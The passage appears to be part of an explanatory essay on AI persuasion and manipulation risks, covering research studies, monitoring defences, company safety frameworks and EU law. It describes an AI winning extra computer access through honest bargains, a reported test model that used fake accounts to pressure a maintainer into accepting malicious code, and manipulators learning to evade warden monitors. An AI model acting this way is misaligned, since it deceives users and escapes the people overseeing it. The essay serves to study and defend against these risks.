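The debaters' contest gives some reason to doubt the forecast. AI's lead came largely from supplying more information. Doubling its claims again, from 37 to 74 per conversation, might add about 2.6 points, but the listener would have only about 11 seconds for each claim. Larger gains would have to come from something else, such as better reasons or relationships that last for months.

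In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) thinks AI could become superhuman at persuasion by honest means alone. The easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits both of you and present true evidence that it does, much as a market maker profits by offering buyers and sellers a trade they want. For example, an AI seeking more access to a company's computers could offer an overworked engineer a real solution that requires that access. This method works only if enough such bargains exist, but it would be hard to guard against because the AI would not be lying.

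Persuasion could lead to a takeover only if a system had harmful aims, pursued them without being asked, and won over people with real power before anyone stopped it. The AI Security Institute and Eastern Eye describe a UK test in July 2026 in which a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The petition study suggests that people will act after a conversation with an AI, but people risk far less by signing a petition than by breaking an employer's rules.

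A system within the human range could still be dangerous, because it could approach many people. If each of 50 employees had an independent 5% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one would agree is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But if each of the 50 people also had a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of nobody reporting it would be only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). A company that makes reporting easy and acts on the reports therefore has a real defence. That defence would weaken if the system learned whom to approach or persuaded the people who audit it, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise.

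### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A chatbot can also make people depend on it without arguing for anything. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

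The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

new activity = original activity + λ × direction

The chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences when λ was 1, and was cold and formal when λ was −1. Each participant talked with one of five versions. The table compares the warm versions (λ above zero) with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

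| Measure | Warm versions' average lead | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points | Fell 1.7 points a week across all versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose 1.9 points a week across all versions |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | – |

People who used the warm versions found them less engaging over time but became sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which a person can want something without liking it. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which rules out all but a very small average benefit over a month.

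The comparison with addiction needs some caution. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and they might feel similarly about losing any pleasant routine. At the end, 44% chose to spend time saying goodbye to it. Much of this was probably politeness, because the odds were half as high in a separate group who had used it only once, which implies that about 28% of them also said goodbye.

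Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants became sadder about endings while liking the chatbot less. About 25% would show this pattern if both measures rose or fell at random, so the figure isn't alarming in itself. The differences between groups are more informative. Warm versions produced about 4 extra cases per 100 people, and about 9 per 100 when the conversations were also about emotional and personal topics. These effects are modest, but they come from one month with an older model.

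Attachment peaked at a warmth level (λ) of 0.5, while the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 behaved like one with a λ of about 0.28, and newer models were becoming warmer. Developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so this training could push models towards the level that creates the most attachment.

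### Delusions and handing over decisions

The four-week study covered the general population, so it can't show what happens to people vulnerable to delusions. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of mental health crises among users and lawsuits over the deaths of young people. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, according to Tech Policy Press. A sycophantic chatbot could plausibly strengthen a false belief by agreeing with it every day. But people also develop delusions without chatbots, and we can't tell from individual cases how often chatbots cause or worsen them.

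Even so, a small risk per person would matter with this many users. If ChatGPT contributed to a crisis in one of every 100,000 weekly users, that would be 12,000 people.

People may also defer to AI because it gives good advice. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

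The distinction is useful, but people could cross the line gradually. Kirk and colleagues measured how much people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and act on its advice. In the first week, those who talked about emotional and personal topics scored 7 points higher on this measure than those who talked about policy. In the fourth week, they scored 10 points higher. This is evidence of growing reliance, but relying on advice about a sister or a job is very different from letting AI run a government. The later steps, in which institutions hand over power and can't take it back, are still assumptions.

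### The benefits of a persuasive explainer

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 replied to that particular evidence. The conversations produced a lasting fall in conspiracy beliefs. A fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true.

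Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which AI persuaded people to *adopt* conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on what the model argues for. In the quiz experiment, too, Claude raised or lowered people's scores depending on which answer it argued for. A clear and accurate explanation at any hour could help someone who can't afford a lawyer a lot, and safeguards that made models worse at explaining would take away some of that help.

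### Accuracy, labels and limits on politics

Training models to be accurate is probably the easiest safeguard to defend. False claims don't seem to be the source of AI's advantage, so developers could remove many of them with little loss. But the model would keep its influence, and it could still mislead people by presenting only the facts that support one side.

Telling people that a message comes from an AI does little to make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages were just as persuasive when readers were told that an AI had written them. Tomaino's experiments suggest that disclosure can make people easier to persuade. Disclosure may still help people decide what to confide, and it would help against fake accounts if the people running them complied. In June 2026, AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems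 say they are AI when users ask.

OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Such a rule can stop customers who obey it or get caught, but not someone running a downloaded model. It also prevents the small groups that might benefit most from using the tools for low-cost advocacy. It doesn't address any political lean in the company's own chatbot.

Outside researchers can check chatbots for a slant by making paired requests, such as one for an essay supporting a tax cut and one for an essay opposing it, and comparing the quality of the replies. In 2025 Anthropic released a test of this kind that others can run. Researchers should test several companies' models together, because if the models share a slant, their influence doesn't average out and switching chatbots wouldn't help. Finding out whether a slant changes anyone's mind also requires an experiment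 on people.

### A second model that warns the user

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a more direct defence. A second model, the warden, read the conversation and privately warned the user when it detected manipulation, but couldn't block messages. With a warden, the manipulative AI's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment decision and 39 for file access, but only 19 in the hiring scenario, where the difference could have been due to chance.

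The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging because people may one day need protection from systems more capable than any they trust. In 16,212 simulated conversations between models, wardens cut manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even weak wardens helped. But a manipulator with information about the warden might learn to avoid triggering its warnings, and a warden that checks for manipulation would find little to flag in Binder's honest bargains.

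False alarms are a larger problem than the headline result suggests. When the AI was honest, the warden made people 8.6 points less likely to reach the appropriate decision. In the hiring scenario, for example, it too often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates for manipulation. If a share q of conversations is manipulative and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden breaks even when

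35.0 × q = 8.6 × (1 − q)

which gives a q of about 20%. If being manipulated is ten times as bad as missing good advice, the break-even share falls to about 2.4%. The warden therefore makes more sense for a conversation with an unknown broker than for every conversation with a chatbot. Not all of the lost 8.6 points was harmful either, since people who refused an honest assistant full access to a folder often offered it the specific files instead.

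### How companies treat persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a possible severe risk in its Preparedness Framework. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political use and investigations of misuse. A critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. A safety researcher defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon.

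A newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. OpenAI defines tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for every risk except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor use after release. Monitoring customers for misuse can catch an influence campaign that uses OpenAI's service, but it wouldn't necessarily detect a slant that the company itself had introduced.

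The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Manipulation may cause less visible harm, through many small losses or a slight shift in a close election.

Google DeepMind's written policy goes further. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its safety framework and began tests that include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a critical capability level for manipulation, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Reaching an earlier alert threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan.

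Google DeepMind (2026) also describes its level for manipulation as exploratory, but has run the tests for it on Gemini 3 Pro. The framework treats manipulation as misuse by people, so a model that persuades people for its own ends would come under a separate part on misalignment. The framework also lets the company count a release as adding little risk if similar public models have few safeguards, so other developers' weak safeguards can justify weaker ones at Google. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

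Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. That was reasonable when models and people appeared to be about equally persuasive. It is harder to defend after the 2026 contest, although the contest didn't show what level of persuasiveness would be dangerous.

### What EU law covers

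The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make informed decisions and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation in harmful ways. The ban probably applies to a chatbot that promotes fraudulent investments, but probably not to one that uses 37 mostly true claims to persuade someone to support a policy, since that chatbot gives reasons and the harm is hard to identify.

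Under the Act's timetable, a duty took effect in August 2026 to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Given the evidence on labels, this should help more against impersonation than against persuasion. The Act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice that helps them comply lists harmful manipulation among those risks, and OpenAI wrote its newer framework partly to meet that code.
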